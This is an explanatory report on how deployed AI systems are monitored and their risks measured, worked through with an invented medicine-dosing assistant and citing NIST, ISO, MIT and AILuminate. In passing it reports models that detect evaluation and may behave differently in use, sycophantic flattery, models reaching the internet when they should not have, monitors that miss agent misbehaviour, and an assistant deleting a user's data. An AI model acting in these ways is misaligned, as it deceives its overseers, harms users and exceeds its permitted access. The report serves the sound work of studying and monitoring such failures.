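# Measuring and Correcting the Risks of Deployed AI Systems

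## What measuring and correcting a deployed AI system involves

A deployed AI system is a model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface, in use by real people or inside an organisation. Measuring and correcting its risks involves finding out how often it fails, judging whether that rate is tolerable, changing the system, and confirming that the change helped. Most of these ideas are older than modern AI. Software teams were moving towards routine automated monitoring of their programs by about 2008, and makers of medical devices have their own risk standard. Language models make the work harder because they produce open-ended text for people whose purposes nobody can list in advance.

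A hypothetical medical-information assistant holds 10 million conversations a week and sometimes states an unsafe medicine dose. All figures for it are illustrative.

### What testing before release cannot show

Developers now commonly test their systems before release. These tests are useful, but their setting limits them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the fact that AI outputs usually vary, and the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. A language model typically picks each next word partly at random, so one correct answer to a test question is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly the thousandth time somebody asks.

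Users vary more than the questions in a test set, which are limited to those its writers thought of. Once the invented dosing assistant is live, a pharmacist may write to it in shorthand, and a parent may give a child's weight in pounds where the assistant assumes kilograms. Using a system can also change people's behaviour. For example, those who have come to trust the assistant may stop reading the label on the bottle. A participant in one of NIST's workshops called this kind of change "interpretive drift" and wanted to know how anyone could document it. The context in which the system is used can change too. If a hospital connects the assistant to its patient records, the earlier test results are for a different system from the one now in use.

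Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which, as Rao and colleagues note, raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. Tests can be too small to reveal rare failures. Suppose the invented assistant states an unsafe dose once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 99 per cent chance of showing no unsafe dose, while the live service would produce about 100 a week. A clean test result could easily give false reassurance. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) cautions that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either low or high.

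### The system and the organisations behind it

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. When a language model processes text, it also produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can read these and alter them during the computation. A deployed system also includes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's messages, and often tools, such as web search or a database of medicines. It may also include filters. Many filters are classifiers, programs (often language models themselves) that label whether text belongs to a category. In the invented dosing assistant, a classifier might flag every reply that contains a dose.

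Some of these parts are easier to change than others. Someone can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without changing the weights. Further training, in which the developer gives the model new examples or rewards some answers over others, changes the weights and can affect behaviour that has little to do with the fault it was meant to fix.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) bases its assessment method on the difference between a model and the system around it. A model with excellent benchmark scores may have a tool that moves money or may read untrusted text, and the human approval step may be a formality. Srivastava therefore wants claims about the whole configuration, for example that a check on the server rejects any refund over the limit, whatever the model writes. An engineer can test that claim directly, and it can still hold after the model is replaced.

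The developer trains the model and the deployer uses it in a product or service, though one company may do both. When they are separate, each has only part of the information. Developers often lack information about how people use their systems, according to NIST, and deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer did not consider. The two may also measure risk differently. In the case of the invented dosing assistant, the deployer holds the conversations and complaints that could be evidence of a problem, but perhaps only the developer can retrain the model to correct it.

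### Terms for risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, an effect that can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. Because the paper is about safety, it gives priority to the Guide 51 definition, which is also more useful for a product that could injure somebody.

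A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a reply recommending ten times the right dose. Harm is the injury, if someone takes it. Likelihood is how probable the harm is and severity is how bad it would be. Exposure is how many people or conversations the hazard can reach, and for how long. Srivastava ties several of these together in a formula for the expected loss from one kind of failure:

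expected loss per conversation = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given harm

In this illustration, the invented dosing assistant gives an unsafe dose in 1 in 100,000 conversations. One in 50 unsafe doses leads to injury, and an injury means three days in hospital on average. The expected loss is then only 0.0000006 hospital days per conversation, but at 10 million conversations a week, it adds up to two injured people and six hospital days.

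The formula is true by definition, so it is useful mainly for keeping the evidence for each factor separate. Sampled conversations help estimate the failure rate, but they contain very little evidence of how often a user acts on a bad answer, which may depend on a warning in the interface or on whether a pharmacist notices the error. Srivastava limits the formula to harms that have a meaningful numerical scale, and treats separately the harm that occurs without a failure, as when someone misuses an accurate answer. Srivastava acknowledges that the wider method has not been validated empirically, but the separation of failure from harm does not depend on that validation.

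Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken all the measures it is going to take. NIST's framework defines the term in two ways. *Framing Risk* uses ISO Guide 73's definition, "risk remaining after risk treatment", whereas NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose a filter blocks 90 of the invented assistant's 100 unsafe doses a week. Guide 73's definition is safer to use because it clearly includes the ten that get through. Someone who took "unmitigated" literally could leave them out, on the ground that the filter had mitigated the risk.

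A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A tester who spends an afternoon getting the invented assistant to suggest an unsafe dose has shown that it can, but has learned almost nothing about how often it does so for ordinary users. Propensity also changes with the system prompt, the tools and the people asking, so a measurement of it applies only to a particular system at a particular time. Most measurement after release is of propensity, but capability still matters where a single occurrence would be disastrous, because a long period without one is then little reassurance.

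### The cycle of work

Work on any one failure has seven steps: define, collect, estimate, decide, correct, check and record. In the invented dosing case, a team would first write down what counts as an unsafe dose, including how far over the recommended maximum it must be and whether a wrong unit counts if the number is right. A list of risk categories can suggest what to look for, but "medical misinformation" is too broad to use for counting failures. The people who collect evidence then use the written definition to label sampled conversations, user complaints and incident reports (some of which the law may require them to file) in the same way.

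They hand on a set of labelled cases, with a note of how each one came to light. The note is needed because a random sample can support an estimate of how often a failure occurs, while complaints mostly show that it exists and what it looks like. If someone mixes the two without marking them, nobody can separate them later. The estimated rate then goes to the decision-makers with a range of uncertainty. They compare it with a level they should have fixed beforehand, and give an instruction to leave the system alone, change it, restrict it or withdraw it.

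Correction turns that instruction into a new version of the system by changing the prompt, training the model further, adding a filter, or combining these. Checking means measuring the new version against the same definition as before and looking for damage elsewhere. For example, a hypothetical assistant that now refuses every question about paracetamol would give no unsafe doses, but it would also withhold safe answers. The record includes the definition, the evidence, the decision and its reasons, and the exact version and date, in the form company policy requires. It is the baseline for the next round, and the failures in it can become test cases for the next release.

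The handovers seem weak in practice. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Better statistics would not close these gaps between estimating and deciding.

Evidence also goes out of date. Srivastava proposes recording, with each piece, the configuration it came from, an expiry date and the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. If the invented assistant were given a new system prompt, its measured rate of unsafe doses would no longer be valid, but a test showing that its medicines database returns the correct maximum dose might still be. The proposal has no track record, but the alternatives, collecting all the evidence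 again after each update or continuing to trust old results, are unattractive.

Teams should be flexible about the order. If a patient is already in hospital, the team can switch off dosing answers first and estimate the rate afterwards. NIST similarly advises that when severe harms are occurring, an organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

### How the management frameworks arrange the same work

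NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, divides the work into four functions. Map covers a system's purpose, context and possible impacts, which roughly corresponds to defining failures. Measure includes collecting, estimating and much of the checking. Manage covers deciding and correcting. Govern applies across the other three and covers responsibilities, policies and documentation. The match with the seven steps is loose, and NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

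NIST lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve after it releases an AI system. In the outcomes it lists, the organisation monitors the system's behaviour in production and tracks unforeseen risks. Users and affected communities can report problems and appeal the system's outcomes. Named people have the responsibility, and the means, to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. The organisation also has plans for incident response, recovery and decommissioning, and tells affected people about incidents and errors.

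The organisation selects its own metrics, starting with the most significant risks, documents any risks it cannot or will not measure, and decides how often to review. It also sets its own risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, since the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST's reason is that acceptable risk depends heavily on the application. That is fair, because a rate of wrong answers that is harmless in a film recommender could be indefensible in a dosing tool. The drawback is that two deployers with the same 100 unsafe doses a week could both follow the framework conscientiously, and one might withdraw the product while the other kept it in use.

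NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment on 9 December, and the accompanying graphic still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to *AI by any other name* (Dickey), so the new label alone does not mean that the NIST framework covers a different class of system.

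ISO 31000 sets out the risk process that many other standards follow, and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies it to AI. An organisation first establishes the scope, the context and the criteria by which it will judge risks. It then identifies risks, analyses their consequences and likelihood, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats those it finds unacceptable. Throughout, it monitors and reviews, communicates and consults, and records and reports, and these activities continue the process after release. Both documents offer guidance and don't impose requirements. The organisation sets its own criteria, and therefore any thresholds.

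"Treatment" in ISO 31000 is also broader than mitigation. It can include transferring a risk, such as to an insurer, or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues avoid the word because neither option makes anyone safer. Insurance might protect the maker of the invented dosing assistant from financial ruin, but it would not prevent overdoses.

ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, specifies a management system for AI, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Like ISO's other management-system standards, it requires the organisation to monitor and evaluate its performance, carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct what falls short, but the organisation decides what to monitor and how. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a functioning process, not that its assistant rarely gives unsafe doses. Srivastava writes more generally that NIST's framework and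 ISO/IEC 42001 define what an organisation should achieve and govern, but leave open the procedure that leads from a test result to a decision to deploy.

The age of the AI standards is a further difficulty. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the standards largely predate general-purpose models and mainly address narrow systems, built for one task. The intended use of a general assistant has no clear boundary, unlike that of a tool that reads X-rays. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Their survey leaves out monitoring, review and recording to limit its scope, so it probably understates the open problems that arise after release.

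NIST has started to work on method as well as outcomes. In August 2026 it published a draft "TEVV-Athlon" framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage procedure that organisations can use to build evaluations suited to their own objectives. The framework may help them choose metrics, but it does not provide an agreed measure that would let an outsider compare two products.

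### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

The study by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the fullest account of how far practice has advanced. Rao and colleagues work or worked at NIST, most of them in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the study gives a total of "over 250" participants. The team also reviewed literature, beginning with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

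Six categories of monitoring came out of this. The examples in the right-hand column belong to the invented dosing assistant.

| Category | What it asks | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of replies with an unsafe dose, week by week |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed look-ups in the medicines database |
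| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether users notice the warning beside a dose |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Messages written to defeat the dosing rules |
| Compliance | Does it meet laws, standards and other rules? | Handling of users' health data |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wide downstream effects? | Fewer people consulting a pharmacist |

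Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap somewhat, so one event can fall under several. The categories still help a team see what it isn't monitoring. A team that watches only the unsafe-dose rate, for example, would cover one row of the table and miss the other five. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers have underexplored human factors.

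Their central finding is that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all at an early stage. Participants complained that teams often lack reliable reference answers for judging outputs, which makes it hard to say whether a system has got worse. They also said that logs are scattered across machines and services, and that detailed monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. Pop-up surveys, one participant said, tend to get answers only from unhappy people, which would skew any rate calculated from them. Another said that practitioners ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. The meaning of "continuous" was also in doubt.

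This evidence about what practitioners find difficult has the usual weaknesses. The two smaller workshops were by invitation, the quotations come from notes rather than recordings, and counting statements shows what people talked about, which may differ from what goes wrong most. The study did not audit any company's monitoring. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, so some of the methods it found missing may have appeared since.

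Later evidence also suggests, though, that it remains unclear who is responsible. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's November bulletin on the findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the respective responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that need clarifying.

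## Turning risk categories into behaviours that can be counted

A team defining a failure usually starts with a risk taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of harm or failure. A good taxonomy helps people notice risks they would have missed and group similar complaints, but its categories are too broad to count until someone has written down which replies qualify.

### Three taxonomies in use

The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled from existing lists (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The December 2025 expansion alone added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

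Slattery and colleagues sort these risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether anyone intended the outcome, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of the AI system itself. About 62 per cent of the risks arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it, but those figures reflect what the writers of risk lists chose to discuss. The repository has no estimates of likelihood or severity, so it cannot be used to determine where most harm occurs.

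NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, is a companion to the main framework. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), data privacy, information security, harmful bias, and "human-AI configuration", which includes relying too much on a system. NIST left out risks for which it saw no empirical evidence in mid-2024.

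AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice. It tests for them with more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private, and an automatic evaluator that labels each reply as violating or not. *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that the first version was in English and that version 1.1 added French in February 2025. The top grade requires violations in fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies. Because the prompts are attempts to draw out bad answers, that percentage does not indicate the failure rate in ordinary use.

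| Taxonomy | Size | Sorts by | Where the invented unsafe dose falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, March 2026 | 1,725 risks in 7 domains and 24 subdomains | Cause and, separately, type of hazard or harm | False or misleading information; lack of capability or robustness; perhaps overreliance |
| Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | 12 risks | A mixture of outcome, object and source | Confabulation; perhaps human-AI configuration |
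| AILuminate, versions 1.0 and 1.1 | 12 hazard categories | Content of a single reply | Specialised advice |

For the last row, raters under AILuminate's guidance check whether medical advice carries a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. A reply recommending ten times the right dose would pass if it also suggested seeing a doctor, while a correct dose with no disclaimer would fail. This rule is workable for a general benchmark whose raters are not pharmacists, but a perfect score in the category would not show how often a dosing assistant recommends unsafe doses.

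### Cause, harm and the people affected

How a team sorts failures affects what it has to measure. The invented assistant produces 100 unsafe doses a week. To sort them by cause, an engineer needs the logs of the failed conversations, which can show how many errors came from an unclear question, the model's arithmetic or an outdated entry in the medicines database. To sort them by harm, the engineer needs evidence from outside the conversations, because the logs end before anyone takes a dose. A doubled dose of a blood thinner can do far more harm than a doubled dose of vitamin C, although each counts as one failure.

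Sorting by the people affected requires a separate denominator for each group. Suppose 60 of the 100 unsafe doses concern children, who are the patients in only 500,000 of the 10 million conversations. The rate is 12 per 100,000 conversations about children and about 0.4 per 100,000 for everyone else. The overall rate of 1 per 100,000 doesn't show this difference, and the team can calculate it only if it also knows how many harmless conversations were about children.

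A team can record the cause, type of harm and people affected for each case. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker classifies reported incidents by these three attributes, among others.

### From a category to a definition

The invented team begins with a category, false or misleading information. It then names a behaviour that somebody could observe in a transcript: the assistant gives a dose that is too high. That still leaves room for argument, because "too high" depends on the patient and on whose maximum the rater uses. An operational definition has to be precise enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually label it alike. The team's first version is this:

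> A conversation is unsafe if at least one reply presents as suitable an amount of a named medicine that is more than 10 per cent above the maximum single or daily dose for the patient described. The reply may state the amount directly or give instructions that add up to it. The maximum is the one in the national formulary on the day of the reply.

The formulary, an official reference work on medicines, gives raters a reference answer, which participants in NIST's workshops said teams often lack. The unit is the conversation, so three bad replies in the same conversation count once. The 10 per cent margin excludes harmless rounding, although a pharmacist might want a smaller margin for medicines whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. Doses that are too low can also be dangerous, for example in epilepsy, but the team gives them a separate label so that the meaning of this one stays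 clear.

A labelling guide then applies the definition to borderline cases.

| Invented borderline case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "500 g" where the right dose is 500 mg | Unsafe | Raters judge the text as written |
| A parent gives a weight of 44 pounds and the reply gives the maximum for 44 kg | Unsafe | The child weighs 20 kg, so the dose is more than double the maximum |
| A parent writes "44" with no unit | Refer to a pharmacist | The weight is unknown |
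| Too high a dose, with advice to check with a pharmacist | Unsafe | The warning may prevent harm but the dose is still wrong |
| Too high a dose, corrected in the next reply | Unsafe | The user may already have acted |
| The reply repeats the user's excessive dose to warn against it | Safe | The reply does not present the dose as suitable |
| A normal dose of a medicine to which the user is allergic | Safe, with a separate label | This is a different failure |

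Different teams could reasonably make some of these choices differently. Under AILuminate's guidance, for instance, raters assume benign intent when a prompt or reply is truly ambiguous, which lowers the count. The maker of a dosing tool might prefer to treat doubtful cases as unsafe until a pharmacist has looked at them.

### Testing the definition on two raters

Two raters now label the same 200 conversations without conferring. The hypothetical team selects conversations where the dose looks doubtful, because a random 200 would almost certainly contain no unsafe dose. Each rater marks 40 as unsafe, and they agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 per cent.

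Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each rater marked a fifth of the conversations at random, both would choose "unsafe" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and "safe" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, making an expected chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

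A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb is to call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the cut-offs are arbitrary. With only 200 conversations, the 95 per cent uncertainty range runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.82.

The counts behind the figure are more informative. Both raters marked 30 conversations unsafe and 150 safe, and each marked another ten unsafe that the other marked safe. Each rater therefore marked 40 conversations unsafe, but they agreed on only 30 of the 50 that at least one of them marked unsafe. The unsafe share of the 200 conversations is 15 per cent if the team requires both raters to mark a conversation unsafe, and 25 per cent if one is enough.

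With a kappa of 0.69, the team can use the definition to pick out cases for review, or to compare two versions of the assistant whose failure rates are far apart. It should not read much into a fall in the failure rate from 20 to 18 per cent, which a change of rater could produce, or settle any individual case on one person's label. For important cases, two people can label each conversation and a pharmacist can resolve the differences. Even experts disagree, as OpenAI found when clinicians rated replies in mental-health conversations.

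Kappa also has two limits. It measures consistency, so two raters who overlook the same mistake count as agreeing. It also depends on how common the failure is in the sample. If each rater marked 1 per cent of conversations unsafe and they agreed on 99 per cent of all conversations, kappa would be only 0.49. The team cannot assume that its kappa of 0.69 would hold in ordinary traffic, where unsafe doses are far rarer.

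The 20 disagreements show what to fix. Suppose 12 of them involve cold remedies containing paracetamol, and only one of the two raters included the user's other paracetamol tablets in the total. The team writes a rule for combined products and repeats the test on new conversations, since the raters have already discussed the old ones.

### The instrument and its owner

Nobody can read 10 million conversations a week, so the team needs another way to measure behaviour. People can label a random sample, a classifier can label every conversation, or people can check part of a classifier's output. Each method should follow the labelling guide, and the team tests any classifier against careful human labels.

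The evaluator used to count violations can have a large effect on the result. To build AILuminate's evaluator, its developers had three people label each reply in a sample and took the majority view. They used these labels to train some of the language models that jointly judge replies. They also designed the evaluator to rarely pass a bad reply, even though this meant failing many good ones, so its counts of violations are probably too high. Much of this error cancels out in the grades, because most of them compare a chatbot with a reference system that the same evaluator has scored. However, the remaining uncertainty for one chatbot can still span more than one grade.

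The definition also needs an owner, and everyone should know who it is. In the invented company, the lead pharmacist approves changes to the guide, settles disputed labels and checks each new edition of the formulary. An engineer has the same responsibility for the classifier. Without these owners, raters would probably start resolving new borderline cases privately, and the definition would change without anyone deciding to change it.

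### Where categories and counts break down

A risk with no category tends to go unmeasured, as sycophancy (a model's excessive flattery or agreement) did at OpenAI before a 2025 update that the company had to withdraw. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover an average of just 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7 per cent include risks from interactions between AI systems. If the invented assistant began exchanging messages with a pharmacy's ordering agent, a team with a typical list would have no category for errors arising from that exchange. An "other" label helps if somebody regularly reads the cases filed under it and creates a new category when a problem recurs.

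Overlapping categories cause the opposite problem, double counting. If one team counts the 100 unsafe doses as confabulation and another counts them as over-reliance, a manager who adds up the categories will report 200 failures. NIST suggests grouping its 12 risks into malfunction, misuse and societal risk, and places data privacy in all three groups. Overlap is acceptable for finding risks, since a failure can have several aspects. For totals, the team should count each event once under a primary label and keep the others as secondary labels. AILuminate has a related weakness because it scores a violating reply under the prompt's category, even when the dangerous content belongs to another.

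Definitions also change, sometimes for good reasons. Suppose the invented team drops its 10 per cent margin and the weekly count rises from 100 to 140, although the assistant's behaviour has not changed. A chart joining the two figures would show a deterioration that never happened. To prevent this, the team can number each version of the definition and label one stored sample under both the old and the new. Ziosi and colleagues similarly recommend that risk registers, organisations' lists of the risks they have identified, include the assumptions behind each entry and a versioned history of its changes.

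Published taxonomies change as well. The MIT domain taxonomy now has 24 subdomains, up from 23 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). In AILuminate, a chatbot can drop a grade even when the categories and its replies stay the same. The reference score comes from the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models, so it can rise when those models improve.

Some harms appear only across many messages. Someone who has stopped phoning the pharmacist and instead asks the invented assistant about the same tablet every morning may send 30 messages a month, each harmless on its own. AILuminate scores one prompt and one reply at a time, and MLCommons excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction. The MIT and NIST lists both include over-reliance but do not provide a way to count it.

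To measure dependence, the team has to follow users over weeks. It might count users who ask about the same medicine on at least 20 days out of 30 and mention at least once that they put off contacting a professional. This count would include some conscientious carers and miss dependent users who never mention a professional, so it is only an indicator, and the team should check it against interviews or surveys. It also requires linking each person's health conversations over time, which is intrusive and isn't necessary for counting unsafe doses.

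### From risks to remedies

Once a team can count a failure, it needs measures that might reduce it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) provides a taxonomy of 831 such measures, taken from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including NIST's Generative AI Profile, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian bill. The researchers first grouped the measures from four documents, then tried the grouping on others and revised it over three rounds. They also tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted them, so people did the extraction.

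The result has four categories and 23 subcategories. Sixteen measures, such as "avoiding hype", fitted none of them.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategory | Example for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) | Weekly sampling of dose answers |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) | An executive with power to withdraw dosing answers |
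| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) | Telling hospitals the measured failure rate |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) | A check of each dose against the medicines database |

Organisational and procedural measures are clearly the most common. About 8 per cent of the total, 69 measures, fall in the three subcategories closest to what a user receives: model alignment, model safety engineering and content safety controls. Many of the rest help people find a problem or assign responsibility for it. Weekly sampling, for instance, would reveal the invented assistant's unsafe doses, but it would prevent further ones only if somebody then changed the system.

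The lower count for technical measures does not mean they matter less. Two of the 13 documents, the NIST profile and a paper from a British government department, supplied 45 per cent of the measures, so the totals partly reflect how finely those two divide their advice. A single entry about training a model to follow human intentions can also cover a whole research field. Saeri and colleagues caution that a measure's frequency may not reflect its importance or adoption, and they did not assess effectiveness or cost.

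The taxonomy also gives little help in choosing a remedy for a particular risk. Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly connect their measures to risks, and four make no connection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a prototype "Navigator" that links its data on risks, incidents and mitigations, which may help a team find candidate remedies. The team still has to match these remedies to causes, and the earlier sorting of failures by cause helps with this. For example, requiring users to choose between pounds and kilograms in the interface would address unclear questions but not an outdated database.

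### The case for and against one shared taxonomy

The best argument for a single taxonomy is that people now use the same words for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Terms for remedies are also used inconsistently. All 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues studied refer to risk management, but with differing scope, and in an earlier survey of AI experts that they cite, 26 per cent answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management". With common terms, a regulator could combine incident reports from several companies, and large comparisons become feasible. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project with MIT researchers that mapped more than 1,000 AI governance documents to common taxonomies.

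However, a shared list can embed one community's assumptions. AILuminate's developers wrote its standard to fit US cultural norms, and its rule on medical disclaimers shows that a general category can suit a specialised product poorly. Whoever maintains the list can also remove items from it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its main framework, as NIST notes on its website. A company that took its categories only from that framework could lose some for reasons unrelated to its own failures. Ziosi and colleagues add that when regulation depends on categories, companies have a reason to describe their systems in ways that put them in a lenient category.

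These objections apply most strongly to a shared list that replaces companies' own lists. A company could report its unsafe doses to outsiders under MIT's "false or misleading information" and keep its own definition for the weekly count, provided it published both. But if two companies defined the same category differently, their rates still wouldn't be comparable. People may also file the same risk under different categories. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside their team would agree on the category, but a rater test like the one for the dosing assistant could check this with little effort.

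## Collecting evidence from use, complaints and incidents

Once raters know what counts as an unsafe dose, they need conversations to label. These can come from logs, classifiers, users, outside testers or news reports, each of which misses some failures.

### Logs and flags

A random sample of logs gives the least distorted picture of ordinary use because it includes failures that nobody noticed. But finding rare failures this way takes a long time. Suppose an assistant gives an unsafe dose in one of every 100,000 conversations, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to review each conversation. Reading 10,000 conversations would take about 333 hours and would probably turn up no unsafe doses. A million conversations would contain about ten, but reading them would take one pharmacist about 18 years of full-time work.

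A classifier can check all 10 million conversations a week, but it finds only the kinds of failure it was designed to find, and it misses some of those and flags some harmless conversations. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, covers a monitor for agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or sending data. It says that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A team should treat flags as cases to check, and correct for the classifier's errors before calculating a failure rate.

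Running a capable language model over every conversation is expensive, so a cheaper filter can come first. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for models that had reached the internet when they should not have. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan looked for simple signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI's LASER method similarly combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to choose the data most worth evaluating. But a case that the first filter misses never reaches the second stage. In the invented assistant, a filter that looks for numbers followed by "mg" or "ml" would miss a reply telling the user to finish the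 packet.

### Complaints, ratings and mood

Users know things that the logs do not contain. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user reported back that all their data was gone.

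Complaints are easy to collect, though somebody has to sort them, and they miss any error the user doesn't recognise. If the invented assistant tells a parent to give twice the right dose, the parent may well thank it. Ratings have the same weakness, and they also favour agreeable answers, which is how they misled OpenAI about its sycophantic update in 2025.

Sheahan's method at OpenAI uses reactions that fall short of a complaint. Reasoning models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, judge whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it, and group the results by theme. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is therefore more efficient, but mood is still a weak signal. If 1 in 100 ordinary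 conversations contained a violation, about 98 in 100 conversations with worsening mood would contain none. People asking about medicines, for example, are often upset for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

Some of the method's successes were also lucky. In one case ChatGPT had polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because it misclassified the distress described in the user's draft messages as the user's own reaction. Sheahan found that newer models were better judges, with severity scores closer to those of human experts, but the test set contained far more problems than real traffic does, so the judges may be less accurate in ordinary use.

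### Analysing conversations in aggregate

In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system designed to let analysts find patterns in conversations without reading them. A language model summarises features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software groups similar summaries, and a model instructed to omit private details writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users and runs a final automated check for descriptions that could still identify someone. Analysts browse the groups that remain.

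Unlike a classifier, Clio doesn't need anyone to name the category beforehand. For the invented assistant, a large group of conversations about converting children's weights could reveal a use that the team's test questions had missed. Clio would be much less useful for counting unsafe doses. A hundred conversations about different medicines, scattered among 10 million, would probably never form a group, and the privacy threshold is designed to remove small groups.

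Anthropic's researchers used this approach in 2025 to study which work tasks people bring to Claude, what values Claude expresses, and how often people seek emotional support from it. *Who's in Charge?*, published by Sharma, McCain and colleagues in January 2026, examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their own value judgements or leading them to act against their values. Roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions.

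Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, so a team that relied on ratings would have missed them or counted them as successes. However, the figures depend on a model's labels and measure only the potential for disempowerment, since transcripts rarely show whether anyone's life went worse as a result.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they might not mention to a friend, let alone to a company's staff. Critics can fairly say that a company is still reading these conversations when it uses software to do so. A description of a group can also expose its members if the group is distinctive enough, and advertisers or the police could later use a system that a company built for safety.

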